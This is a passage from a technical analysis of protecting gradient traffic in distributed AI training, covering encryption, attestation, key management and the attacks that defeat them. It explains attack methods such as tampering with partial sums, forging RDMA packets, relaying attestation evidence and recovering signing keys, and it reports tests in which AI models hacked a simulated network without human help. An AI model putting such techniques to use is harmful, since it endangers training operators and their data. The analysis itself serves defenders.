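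The same conflict arises inside a server, where NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips connect the accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing blocks multicast, in which the switch copies one message to several accelerators. Software that uses multicast to speed up an all-reduce has to use another method.

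NVIDIA chose to trust the switches in Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-accelerator mode. To improve performance, it left the links unencrypted and included four switches in the protected group. NVIDIA extends attestation to the switches, so the customer can check the configuration of both the switches and the accelerators. A reply on the company's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on these links, but adds that equipment for reading them may be hard to obtain.

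Workers could also check a switch's sum without repeating the addition. Gorbunov and colleagues use a test of this kind on the workers that combine chunks, and it could be adapted to a plain sum. Once everyone has the result, the workers jointly draw a random vector z. Each worker then sends the others the inner product of z and its own gradient, a single number, in an authenticated message. These numbers should add up to the inner product of z and the switch's sum. The switch can't tailor a false sum to pass the test because nobody knows z in advance. Unlike a tag, this check can allow for rounding errors, but it would then also miss equally small changes to the sum.

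### What HEAR protects

HEAR lets a switch add gradients without being able to read them. Each worker adds pseudorandom numbers to its values, chosen so that most of them cancel in the sum. With the same three gradients in tenths, arithmetic modulo 100 and the random numbers 40, 17 and 63, the workers send:

- **Worker 0:** 2 + 40 − 17 = 25
- **Worker 1:** −1 + 17 − 63 = −47, which is 53 modulo 100
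- **Worker 2:** 5 + 63 = 68

The switch adds 25, 53 and 68 to get 146, which is 46 modulo 100. The workers subtract the remaining 40 and recover 6, which stands for 0.6.

These numbers reveal nothing about the gradients to the switch, but the switch can still change the result. If it subtracts 2 from the encrypted sum, the workers decrypt 4 and apply 0.4. HEAR's floating-point version multiplies the values by random numbers instead of adding them, so a switch that flips the sign bit of the encrypted sum also flips the sign of the decrypted sum.

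HEAR's encryption therefore protects secrecy but not integrity. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge this, calling homomorphic encryption "malleable by design", and their threat model mainly covers an attacker who reads network traffic. Adding the homomorphic tags described above would provide integrity for integer sums. The reported throughput, about 80% of an ordinary all-reduce, is for encryption without the tags.

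### Proof for a third party

Suppose two companies train a model together and company B receives a damaging update from company A. A message authentication code made with a key that only they share would convince B that A sent the update, but it would not convince an auditor or a court. *Federated Learning is Better with Non-Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains that verifying such a code takes the same secret key as making it. B could therefore have written the update and computed the code itself.

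If A had signed the update, B could show it to anyone who has A's public key. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation, because A can't credibly deny having signed, though it could still claim that somebody stole its private key. B would have to keep the update, or a signed hash of it, with the labels for its job and iteration.

When one company runs all the workers, it has less need to convince outsiders, and message authentication codes are enough to detect tampering in transit. Signatures could still help with an internal investigation, since a compromised receiver can't fabricate evidence against an uncompromised sender. A worker can hash its whole update and sign only the hash instead of signing every packet or chunk separately.

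*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) presents a protocol design, not a production system. Several aggregators sum the participants' masked gradients. They also sign the sums and the resulting model with threshold signatures, which are valid only if enough aggregators take part.

Suppose there are four aggregators, at most one is malicious, and a valid signature requires three of the four. Correct aggregators never sign two different sums for the same step. If one sum has a valid signature, at least two correct aggregators signed it, so at most two aggregators can sign a different sum. Since a valid signature requires three, the malicious aggregator can't give different participants different validly signed sums.

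### Valid signatures on false gradients

A signature proves who sent a gradient but doesn't prove that the sender computed it honestly. In the experiments by Gorbunov and colleagues, malicious workers sent their true gradients multiplied by −1,000, gradients calculated from the wrong labels, or genuine gradients that were 1,000 iterations old. An attacker who controls a worker can sign any of these with the worker's private key. Commitments don't prevent this, because the worker can broadcast the hash of a false gradient and then send that gradient.

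Detecting such attacks requires checking the values that workers send. An auditor can recompute them, or software can compare them with what the worker would normally send. *SENTINEL* (2026) takes the second approach for training in which different workers hold different layers of the model. Separate verifier machines compare the workers' output with momentum, a running average of earlier values. If they detect tampering, they can pass on the average in place of the suspect gradient so that training continues.

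Checking individual workers requires each worker's gradient before it is summed with the others, and a ring all-reduce doesn't preserve these separate gradients. Even when they are available, an attack can be hard to recognise. In one of Gorbunov and colleagues' tests, the attackers colluded to keep their false gradients within the normal variation between workers. Guaranteeing recovery from this attack required two auditors per iteration, while one was enough for every other attack they tried.

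## What a compromised gateway, switch, network card or host can change

An attacker who controls a worker can put valid tags on false gradients, whichever protocol carries them. An attacker who controls another part of the route, such as a switch or the fibre, can pass off false gradients only if the data is unprotected or they can get a valid tag.

The table compares six attackers in the two-site example, where worker 1 sends a partial sum to worker 2. "Alter" means the attacker can change the message, or insert a false one, without worker 2 detecting it. "Disrupt" means the attacker can only drop, delay or reroute the message.

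| The attacker controls | No protection | MACsec on every link | IPsec between gateways | Card to card | Process to process | Accelerator to accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre between the sites | alter | disrupt | disrupt | disrupt | disrupt | disrupt |
| A gateway | alter | alter | alter | disrupt | disrupt | disrupt |
| A switch inside a site | alter | alter | alter | disrupt | disrupt | disrupt |
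| Worker 1's or 2's network card | alter | alter | alter | alter | disrupt | disrupt |
| Worker 1's or 2's host operating system | alter | alter | alter | alter | alter | disrupt |
| Another worker | alter | alter | alter | alter with a group key, otherwise disrupt | alter with a group key, otherwise disrupt | disrupt |

The table assumes that each attacker controls nothing else, that the operator uses strict settings, and that each pair of accelerators has its own key. It also assumes that the protocols encrypt the gradients. If the protocols only authenticate the gradients, an attacker on the route can also read them wherever a cell is marked "disrupt".

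### Fibre, gateways and switches

An attacker who splices equipment into the fibre between the sites can rewrite unprotected packets. Any of the five protections prevents this, although a gateway tunnel wouldn't prevent the same attack on a cable inside either site.

A compromised gateway can alter gradients under both MACsec and IPsec because it removes one authentication tag and makes the next. With card-to-card authentication, an attacker would also need a key from one of the cards.

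A compromised switch inside a site can change much the same things as a compromised gateway. MACsec ports decrypt the data before the switch forwards it, and a gateway tunnel doesn't cover the site's internal network. A switch that sums gradients is an exception to the last three columns, because it has to read and change the data.

Spreading packets over many paths limits how much a single switch can alter. Hoefler and colleagues describe a network with 64 endpoints and 8-port switches, which has 16 equally short paths between endpoints in different groups. An attacker on one of those paths would handle about one packet in 16. For a 400 MB bucket, that is still 25 MB, or more than six million 32-bit numbers. But the switch next to the network card usually handles every packet, however many paths lie beyond it.

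### Adding 3 to a sum

The effect of an altered message depends on whether it carries a partial sum or the final sum. Suppose workers 0, 1 and 2 compute gradients of 3, 6 and 9 for one parameter in chunk a. Worker 0 sends 3 to worker 1, which adds 6 and sends 9 to worker 2. Worker 2 adds its own 9 and sends the total, 18, to worker 0, which forwards it to worker 1. Each worker divides the total by three and updates its model with the mean, 6.

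Now suppose an attacker adds 3 to one of these messages:

| Altered message | Mean at worker 0 | Mean at worker 1 | Mean at worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Partial sum from worker 1 to worker 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Finished sum from worker 2 to worker 0 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Finished sum from worker 0 to worker 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

If the attacker changes the partial sum from 9 to 12, worker 2 computes a total of 21 and distributes it. All three workers apply a mean of 7, so their copies of the model still match, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

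A change to the finished sum reaches only the workers downstream. If the parameter was 10 and the software subtracts a tenth of the mean, worker 2 ends up with 9.4 and the other two with 9.3. The workers then compute their next gradients from different models. They could detect this by comparing hashes of their parameters. An attacker in the network can't hide the difference by altering every copy of the finished sum, because worker 2 computed the sum itself and its copy never crosses the network.

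Partial sums are therefore the better target. In a ring, each connection between neighbours carries every chunk except one as a partial sum, so an attacker on one connection can shift two thirds of the gradient in a ring of three workers and 99.9% of it in a ring of 1,000.

A compromised gateway can shift every chunk of the summed gradient. A ring that spans two sites crosses between them in both directions, and the gateway handles both crossings. Each crossing carries partial sums of all chunks but one, and the missing chunk is different for each crossing, so every chunk passes through the gateway as a partial sum at least once.

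Many training programs scale down an averaged gradient if it is unusually large. This limits the damage from one altered sum, but the attacker can still choose the direction of the update and repeat the change in later iterations.

### Network cards that hold the keys

The most debatable cell in the table is the one for a compromised network card under card-to-card authentication. PSP cards never reveal their device key, but an attacker who controls the card's firmware may not need to read it. The card receives the partial sum before computing the tag, so the firmware could change the sum from 9 to 12 and have the hardware compute a valid tag for 12.

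Keeping the key in hardware is still useful, because an attacker who can't copy the key can't use it on another machine and loses access to it when the operator replaces the card.

Even a card with genuine firmware can put valid tags on forged messages. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker with an ordinary user account on the victim's machine could insert packets into the victim's RDMA connections, including connections that belonged to the operating system's kernel. The attack also worked when the card protected the traffic with IPsec, because the card encrypted and tagged packets for both the attacker and the victim, neither of whom had the keys. RDMA packets don't identify the connection they came from, so the receiving card accepted the forged ones as the victim's.

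The researchers used the attack to read and change data on remote storage drives, but it works on RDMA connections in general. The attacker and the victim must share a physical network card, with no virtualization separating them. Many large training jobs have whole servers to themselves, so the attack is less of a concern for their operators than for operators who let several users share a machine.

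Ultra Ethernet was partly a response to such findings. Its packets carry a 24-bit job number that the receiving card uses to find the right process. The job number would help against a local impostor only if the sending machine stopped programs from using another job's number.

Taranov and colleagues also propose that storage software authenticate the source and content of its own requests. The equivalent for gradients is a tag made by the training process. A compromised network card can't compute that tag, and it can't replace the gradients after the check if the receiver verifies and uses a private copy, but it can still drop them.

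### Hosts that control the training process

A compromised host operating system can copy the training process's keys and use them to compute valid authentication tags for false gradients. Sending gradients directly from the accelerator to the network card doesn't prevent this, because the operating system still controls the accelerator's driver.

Under PSP, a connection key stolen from a host is useful for at most about two days if operators replace the network card's device key once a day, which the Linux kernel documentation describes as usual. The card keeps the previous device key for one more day so that existing connections can continue. However, an attacker who still controls the host can copy the new connection keys too.

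Some cards let the host request the key for any index, so when a server changes hands, the earlier operating system could have collected keys for future connections. The documentation says the driver for such a card should replace the device key twice when it starts, which makes all the old keys useless.

The "disrupt" cell for accelerator-to-accelerator protection is correct only if the accelerator's driver runs inside a protected virtual machine and attestation works. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off a fake accelerator as genuine. NVIDIA's products provide accelerator-to-accelerator protection only inside a server or a rack, because gradients that travel further pass unencrypted through the protected virtual machines.

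### Forged messages from another worker

Another worker in the job can send worker 2 a packet that appears to come from worker 1, even if it isn't on the route between them. ReDMArk (Rothenberger et al., 2021) showed that ordinary RDMA resists this poorly. According to slides for the OpenFabrics Alliance, the team found ten vulnerabilities, implemented six attacks, considered four kinds of attacker and proposed eight mitigations.

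Taranov and Rothenberger published the code for several of the tests. The vulnerabilities they list include memory access keys that are not random enough, sequential connection numbers, and the lack of encryption and authentication. RDMA relies on these keys and numbers to block unauthorized access. An attacker who guesses them can forge packets, and the receiving card has no cryptographic check to detect the forgery. The attacks include inserting packets under a false identity, accessing memory without authorization, and forcing connections into an error state so that they stop working.

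Forged or altered packets can do more than corrupt a gradient. In their earlier work on sRDMA, Taranov and colleagues point out that when RDMA traffic carries program code, an attacker can change a packet to insert their own code into the remote machine. Gradients aren't code, but a forged clear-to-send message could make a worker write its gradients to the wrong place.

The damage can also be hard to investigate. Xing and Hsu, summarizing this line of research, note that RDMA systems can't produce forensic audit trails. The network cards write to memory without involving the operating system, so the usual access-recording software doesn't log the transfer.

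These findings still apply to networks that use ordinary RDMA. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an open design for RDMA network cards, cites earlier work showing how easily attackers can hijack existing connections.

MACsec doesn't stop another worker from sending forged packets, because the packets enter the network through a legitimate port. Each link then adds a valid tag to them. A gateway tunnel does the same for packets that cross between sites. Operators can make the attack harder by configuring switches to reject packets with false source addresses.

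Authentication tags made by network cards or training processes stop the attack only if each pair of endpoints has its own key. Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode and NCCL's TLS option both rely on a shared key. Even with separate keys, a worker can send false values for its own contribution.

### How realistic are these compromises?

Attackers have taken over the kinds of devices that protect traffic between sites. In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to examine their Cisco ASA devices, which serve as firewalls and VPN gateways. Attackers had used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on such devices and had changed the read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades.

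A month earlier, CISA and agencies in several other countries had warned about Chinese state-sponsored attacks on telecommunications networks. The attackers targeted large backbone routers and the routers at the edges of providers' and customers' networks, and often modified them to keep long-term access.

Both campaigns involved espionage, not training clusters, and they provide little evidence of how often attackers could compromise the newer routers that join AI sites. But they show that an attacker can gain a position on the route by compromising the encrypting gateway itself, and that restarting or upgrading the gateway may not remove the attacker.

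The evidence for network cards is weaker. *ReDMArk* and *NeVerMore* exploited flaws in how working cards handle connections. Neither replaced the firmware, which an attacker would need to do to change gradients inside the card before it tags them.

AI models have made hosts and company networks easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

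GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real operator might notice an intrusion and respond within five hours.

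Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The test is probably better evidence about hosts than about switches or network cards, since it measured whether a model could get through a company's network, not whether it could rewrite a device's firmware.

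Hosts also run software with many known flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Most training servers run Linux, and installing a new kernel usually means restarting the machine, so an operator may be tempted to delay the update until a long training run has finished.

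Horne warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The trend strengthens the case for protection that doesn't depend on the host operating system, but it doesn't show that attackers are already tampering with gradients.

### Loss and delay

Authentication can't make a device deliver a message. If a switch drops a packet, the receiver finds a gap in the sequence numbers and the sender resends the packet. The gradient stays correct, but the job slows down.

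Even a low rate of loss can be costly over a long distance. On the 83-kilometre link mentioned earlier, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, a connection running at 400 gigabits per second has

400 × 10⁹ × 0.0009 ÷ 8 = 45 million bytes

in transit, or about 11,000 packets of 4 KiB. Some transports respond to a lost packet by resending everything that came after it. Ultra Ethernet's ordered mode works this way. If a gateway dropped one packet in 11,000 on such a connection, useful throughput could fall by about half. Ultra Ethernet's unordered mode avoids most of this waste because the receiver can keep the later packets and request only the missing one.

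An attacker can also slow the whole job by delaying one worker's traffic, since an all-reduce finishes only when the last chunk arrives. In a job with 10,000 accelerators, delaying one worker's packets by a second could waste up to 2.8 accelerator-hours per iteration. The operator may find it hard to tell the attack from a faulty cable or an overloaded switch.

Dropping messages can change the gradient if the training software carries on without workers it can't reach. Suppose workers 0, 1 and 2 have gradients of 3, 6 and 9, so the correct mean is 6. An attacker who cuts off worker 2 lowers the mean to (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, while cutting off worker 0 raises it to (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. Every tag is valid in both cases. Dropping messages lets the attacker choose whose data to leave out, but not set the mean to an arbitrary value. Software that stops and waits for the missing worker avoids this bias,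 but lets the attacker halt the job.

Rerouting gives the attacker little more than delay if the endpoints authenticate the messages, since the wrong card should reject a diverted packet.

### Forced congestion

Authentication can stop outsiders from forging some congestion messages. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues found that an attacker with administrator rights on one machine could slow down other machines' network cards by sending them false congestion notices, and that IPsec between the two ends of the connection would prevent this.

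A switch on the route doesn't have to forge a notice, because it can put congestion marks on genuine packets, and those marks have no authentication. How much this slows the job depends on how the sender responds. Ultra Ethernet's main congestion-control algorithm considers both the mark and the round-trip time:

| Congestion mark | Round trip | Sender's response |
|---|---|---|
| yes | short | no change |
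| yes | long | slows down sharply |
| no | short | speeds up quickly |
| no | long | speeds up gently |

False marks alone therefore have little effect on the sending rate under this algorithm. A compromised switch would also have to delay the packets, which it can easily do. Ultra Ethernet has another, optional algorithm in which the receiver sets how much each sender can send. It doesn't use the marks, but it can't respond to congestion inside the network, so Hoefler and colleagues recommend running both algorithms in networks that lack full capacity between all endpoints.

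Senders can also use congestion marks to choose between paths. If a compromised switch marks too many packets, senders may move their traffic to another path. An attacker who wants more traffic to pass through the switch could erase genuine marks so that a congested path looks clear.

A worker can cause congestion without controlling a switch. If worker 0 sends worker 2 useless data at full speed, worker 1's gradients may get only half the capacity of worker 2's link. Four such senders would leave worker 1 with a fifth. Worker 2's card can discard packets that fail authentication, but only after those packets have used the link's capacity.

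Some Ethernet networks prevent packet loss by letting a device signal its neighbour to stop sending temporarily. The neighbour's buffers then fill, and it may have to pause other devices in turn. Hoefler and colleagues call this congestion spreading. A single compromised device can therefore slow traffic that never passes through it.

### Traffic analysis

Encryption hides the gradients but not how much data the workers send or when. An observer can learn a good deal from this. In a ring of eight workers, each worker sends 1.75 times the size of its gradient. If an observer sees each one send 3.5 GB in every iteration, the gradient takes up

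3.5 GB ÷ 1.75 = 2 GB.

If the workers use 2 bytes per number, the model has about a billion parameters. This estimate works only for ordinary data-parallel training, because jobs that split the model between workers exchange other data too. The time between bursts shows how long each iteration takes, and a long gap may reveal a failure or a restart.

Attackers may not need access to the route to gather this kind of information. *Pythia* describes side channels in RDMA systems, which reveal information through the behaviour of shared hardware instead of the data itself. An attacker on a separate client machine could accurately identify which items a victim was accessing in a storage system. Gradient exchanges follow a regular pattern, so the addresses they use probably reveal less than those in a storage system. Still, authenticating every message would not close these side channels, because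 the attacker doesn't have to alter or forge any of the victim's traffic.

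## Tying keys to the workload

A valid tag shows that the sender had the right key, so what it proves about the sender depends on how the sender got that key. In a training job, a receiver must verify that a message came from, say, rank 1 of the current job, and that rank 1 has run approved software since the last restart. Most key-management systems are designed to identify longer-lived entities, such as ports, gateways and services.

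### Whose identity a key proves

| Arrangement | A valid key shows that the sender is | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec Key Agreement | a port on an authorized device | the network administrator or an authentication server |
| IKEv2 | a gateway or host with an accepted certificate | the certificate authority |
| PSP | the other end of one connection | the software that passed on the key |
| Ultra Ethernet | some member of the secure domain | the management entity |
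| SPIFFE | a program that fits a registered description | the identity server and the agent on the host |
| ALTS | a program running as a particular service | Google's cluster-management software |
| Attested channel | approved software on genuine hardware | the chip maker and whoever approves the software |

MACsec Key Agreement, part of IEEE's 802.1X standard, starts from a secret shared by the ports on a link. An administrator can enter it on each device, or the devices can obtain it by authenticating to a central server with certificates. From this secret the ports derive one key to authenticate the protocol's own messages and another to encrypt the keys they distribute. They elect one port as the key server, which generates the traffic key and sends it encrypted to the others. Every two seconds, the ports also exchange short messages listing the peers they have recently heard from, so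 an attacker can't impersonate a live device by replaying an old message. None of these steps depends on the job, so a server's port uses the same key whether the server is training a model, running another customer's program or idle.

IKEv2 identifies the gateways at the two ends of a tunnel. They exchange Diffie–Hellman values and nonces, from which both compute the same secret. Each gateway then signs its own first message, the other gateway's nonce and a value computed from its own identity. An attacker in the middle could substitute a different Diffie–Hellman value, but would need a gateway's private key to sign the altered exchange. As with MACsec, all jobs that send traffic through the tunnel share the same gateway identity.

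The channel that delivers a PSP key determines which endpoints the key is tied to. If two training processes authenticate each other over TLS and then exchange PSP keys, each key belongs to a connection between those processes. If two host services handle the authentication and exchange for them, each key belongs to a connection between the hosts. An Ultra Ethernet tag normally shows only that the sender is a member of the domain.

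SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs. A name looks like a web address, for example spiffe://lab.example/job42/rank1, and a program usually proves it with a short-lived certificate. In SPIRE, the reference implementation, an agent on each machine first proves the machine's identity to a central server. When a process requests a certificate, the agent uses the operating system to identify the process's user account or container, and supplies the certificate if that matches a registered entry. Certificates last one hour by default, and the agent renews them.

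The workers in a job usually run the same container image under the same account, so a simple registration gives them all the same name. To tell them apart, the scheduler has to label each container with its rank, and the operator has to register an entry for each label.

Google's ALTS, which protects calls between the company's own services, has a similar limitation. Its certificates identify the account a program runs under instead of the machine, so a service keeps the same identity when it moves to another machine. This works well when any copy of a service can answer a request. But in an all-reduce the copies have different roles, and a certificate that identifies only the training service would let worker 0 pose as worker 1.

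### One job from admission to lockout

Suppose job 42 has three workers and is in membership epoch 7, meaning its set of workers has changed or restarted several times. The operator uses attestation and short-lived certificates. Worker 2's server then stops responding.

| Step | What happens | Who could admit an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The scheduler assigns rank 2 to a server | the scheduler, or anyone who can change its records |
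| Proof | The server's hardware signs evidence of the software it is running, and a verifier compares it with an approved list | the verifier, the chip maker, or anyone with a stolen attestation key |
| Credential | A certificate authority issues a one-hour certificate for job 42, rank 2, epoch 7 | the certificate authority, or a host agent that makes the request |
| Key agreement | Worker 2 and its neighbours check certificates and agree pairwise keys | anyone with a worker's private key; in Ultra Ethernet, the management entity |
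| Failure | The scheduler stops hearing from worker 2 and marks it as failed | the monitoring software, which can open a vacancy that doesn't exist |
| Replacement | Rank 2 starts on another server, which goes through the same checks | the scheduler, or anyone who controls the pool of spare servers |
| Lockout | The job moves to epoch 8, and workers delete the keys from epoch 7 | whoever announces the epoch, or any worker that still accepts old keys |

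Even with attestation, the customer has to trust the scheduler. Attestation can show that a server runs the approved training program, but not that this server should be rank 2 of job 42. An attacker who controls the scheduler could start a genuine copy of the program and give it poisoned training data, and it would pass every check. The customer can reduce this risk by signing a list of the approved software, its settings, the data and the number of workers. The certificate authority would then refuse any request that doesn't match the list.

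A worker that stops responding may still be running. A compromised switch could delay worker 2's messages until the scheduler replaces that worker, leaving two servers with valid certificates for rank 2. If the system waits for the old certificate to expire, which could take up to an hour, the old worker could take part in up to 360 ten-second iterations.

Programs normally check a certificate only when they open a connection, so a connection opened a minute before the certificate expires can stay open for days. The other workers therefore have to close their connections to the old worker 2, reject certificates for epoch 7 and agree on new keys. The short certificate lifetime is still worthwhile because it limits the damage if the old worker was compromised and some other service is never notified of the change.

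The announcement of epoch 8 needs protection too. Its sender should sign the epoch number together with the new list of members and their public keys. Otherwise, an attacker who can change the list can add a worker without stealing anyone's key. Workers must also reject any epoch lower than the last one they accepted, or an attacker could replay the announcement of epoch 7 and bring the removed worker back.

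### The party that hands out Ultra Ethernet keys

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) gives much of this work to the management service introduced earlier, which it calls the secure domain management entity. This entity creates domains, admits and removes cards, assigns their identifiers and distributes the keys. It may also be part of the software that launches jobs, in which case an attacker who takes over that one system can both choose the impostor and give it the key.

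The standard leaves the most important admission checks to vendors. It does not specify how the entity authenticates or attests a card, or how the two communicate. Vendors can therefore fit the protocol into existing schedulers, but two networks with identical packet protection may differ greatly in how easily an impostor can join. An operator comparing products therefore has to ask about admission separately.

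Ultra Ethernet's own key epochs keep nonces unique but do not revoke any card's access. In cluster mode, a new epoch also changes the packet keys, but a removed card that still has the domain key can compute the new ones as easily as the remaining members can.

To remove a card, the entity has to replace the domain key or create a new domain without the card. A replacement proceeds in four steps:

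1. The entity tells all the cards in the domain to move to a new key.
2. Each card installs the new key beside the old one and accepts packets protected by either.
3. The cards begin sending with the new key and reset their packet counters and epochs.
4. After a transition period, they stop accepting the old key and silently drop packets that use it.

This procedure lets a job continue without losing packets, so it is convenient for routine key changes. It is less suitable for expelling a compromised card, which can keep sending valid packets under the old key until the transition ends. In that case, the operator would do better to pause the job and disable the old key before resuming.

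The new key must also be independent of the old one. The standard allows the entity to send either a new key or instructions for deriving one. If the instructions start from the old key, a removed card that learns them can derive the new key too. The removed card could also decrypt a new key sent under the old domain key, so the entity should send the new key to each remaining card over a separate protected channel.

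A domain may also outlast its job. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium allows administrators to keep a domain's state between runs to shorten start-up. If they keep the key too, a card from one job could forge messages in the next. Creating a new domain for each job would avoid this but slow start-up.

### When something else holds the worker's key

A certificate may name a worker even though other software holds the worker's private key. In SPIRE, the host agent generates the key pair, obtains the certificate and passes both to the process through a local connection. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the keys of every worker on that server. With ALTS, programs on Google's cloud similarly ask a service outside their virtual machine to carry out the handshake. The peer receives the program's name, but it also has to trust the service that carried out the handshake.

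Letting an agent generate the worker's private key is convenient because the training software needs little security code and the agent can renew certificates in the background. This does little harm if the worker already trusts its host completely. But if the worker runs in a protected virtual machine and the agent runs outside it, this arrangement defeats the purpose of the protection. In that case, the worker should generate its private key inside the virtual machine and send out only the public key for certification.

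Network cards create a similar gap, since a card that holds the keys has to match each packet to the process it belongs to. In Ultra Ethernet, the receiving card uses a packet's job number to determine where to deliver it, but the sending side depends on privileged software, including the operating system's driver, to assign the correct job number and security settings. The standard assumes that this software is uncompromised.

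Suppose worker 1 shares a server and a card with a malicious program. If the program can get the driver to give it job 42's settings, the card will put valid tags on the program's messages. The attack on RDMA with IPsec described earlier exploited the same kind of gap. Ultra Ethernet requires a check that each service uses its assigned domain, which should stop an ordinary program but not one that controls the driver.

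### Binding evidence to the key exchange

If a worker's host might be compromised, its peers need evidence of what the host is running. Attestation provides this, but only if the evidence describes the machine they are communicating with.

Suppose worker 1 asks worker 2 for attestation evidence and includes a fresh random number, so that old evidence won't work. An attacker who has replaced worker 2 with an unprotected server forwards the number to a genuine protected machine elsewhere, which returns signed evidence containing the number. The attacker passes this evidence to worker 1. Every signature is valid, so worker 1 accepts the evidence and agrees on keys with the unprotected server.

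To stop this relay, the evidence has to include the key that worker 2 will use:

1. Worker 1 sends a fresh random number r.
2. Worker 2 generates a key pair inside its protected virtual machine. It asks the processor to sign evidence that contains a hash of r, the public key, and the job, rank and membership epoch.
3. Worker 1 checks the processor's certificate, the measurement of the software and the hash.
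4. Worker 2 signs the messages of the key exchange with its private key.
5. Worker 1 verifies this signature with the public key from the evidence, and both workers derive their shared keys.

The attacker can still relay the evidence, but can't complete step 4 without the private key inside the genuine machine. Intel's and AMD's evidence formats each reserve 64 bytes for data of this kind, enough for a SHA-512 hash.

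The protected software must also control what goes into those 64 bytes. If it accepts any value from outside, the attacker can submit a hash of their own public key and get genuine evidence for it. A verifier that checks only the signature and the hash won't notice, so the approved list should exclude software that accepts any outside value.

The accelerator signs its own evidence, so it needs a separate check. The safest arrangement is for the virtual machine to verify the accelerator before sharing data with it, and for worker 1 to verify that the virtual machine runs software that does this. If worker 1 instead collected one valid statement from a processor and another from an accelerator, the two statements could come from different servers.

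Evidence also doesn't show where a machine is. An attacker could buy a genuine server, install the approved software and tamper with its hardware at leisure. The operator can guard against this by comparing the chip's identifier with a list of the servers it owns or rents.

### Letting a protected virtual machine accept a network card

TDISP, a standard from the industry group that maintains PCIe, lets a protected virtual machine give a particular device direct access to its private memory, so that gradients can bypass the shared buffer described earlier:

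1. The hypervisor assigns the network card, or one of several virtual cards that it provides, to the virtual machine.
2. Trusted firmware on the processor authenticates the card through a protocol called SPDM. The card supplies a certificate and signed measurements of its own firmware, and the two sides agree keys to encrypt and authenticate their traffic on the bus.
3. The processor's firmware tells the card to lock its configuration.
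4. The virtual machine examines the certificate, the measurements and a report of the card's settings and memory ranges.
5. If the virtual machine accepts them, the card starts running and can read and write the private memory opened to it. If someone changes the locked settings, the card has to leave this state, and the virtual machine must check it again before trusting it.

The hypervisor still chooses the card and can remove it, but it can't secretly replace an approved card with one that lacks a valid certificate. Switches inside the server can also forward encrypted PCIe traffic without holding the keys, so PCIe traffic, like network traffic, can be protected either hop by hop or end to end.

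Gradients get a faster route that is safe from other devices on the bus, but the card becomes one of the trusted components. The virtual machine can confirm that the card runs approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

A TDISP check is also local to one worker. When worker 1's virtual machine checks its card, worker 2 gets no assurance about that card unless worker 1 includes the result in its own evidence or runs software that refuses unapproved cards. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's standard does not cover the link between its endpoints and TDISP, so someone has to make sure that the virtual card the virtual machine approved is the one that received the key for job 42. Otherwise, the TDISP check and the domain key could both be correct but belong to different tenants of the same physical card.

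### Stolen attestation keys

In 2025, several teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat attestation cheaply. A team led by researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its DDR4 memory and redirects memory accesses. The device undermined protections from Intel and AMD. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which also connects to the memory bus, and used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server.

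TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a team that included some of the same researchers, extended the attack to the DDR5 memory of newer servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. It exploits the fact that these processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. While the processor signs a message, an attacker who records the bus can recognize repeated values and work out the secret number k that the signing software chose for that signature. An elliptic-curve signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the message and n is the order of the curve's group, the private key d follows from

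d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

One signature with a known k is therefore enough to recover the private key. The team recovered Intel attestation keys from a fully updated server and signing keys from AMD-protected virtual machines. They also used forged Intel evidence to bypass NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that a customer would believe an AI workload was protected when it wasn't.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks with equipment on the memory bus are outside their threat models, and AMD did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said physical controls can reduce the risk. These replies match the companies' published limits, and an operator that trains in its own guarded buildings may reasonably accept them. They are less reassuring to a customer who uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the servers' owner, which has the physical access needed for these attacks.

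An attacker who extracts one key from an opened server can also produce valid evidence on any other machine until the chip maker revokes the key. The forged evidence still carries the identifier of the chip that the key came from, so an operator who checks it against a list of expected chips would catch it if that chip was not one of their own. If the chip was on the list, the operator would have to notice the same identifier in two places or rely on hardware inspections.

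### Moving to post-quantum key agreement

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most of these systems use. Post-quantum algorithms use different mathematics. The US standards for them include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

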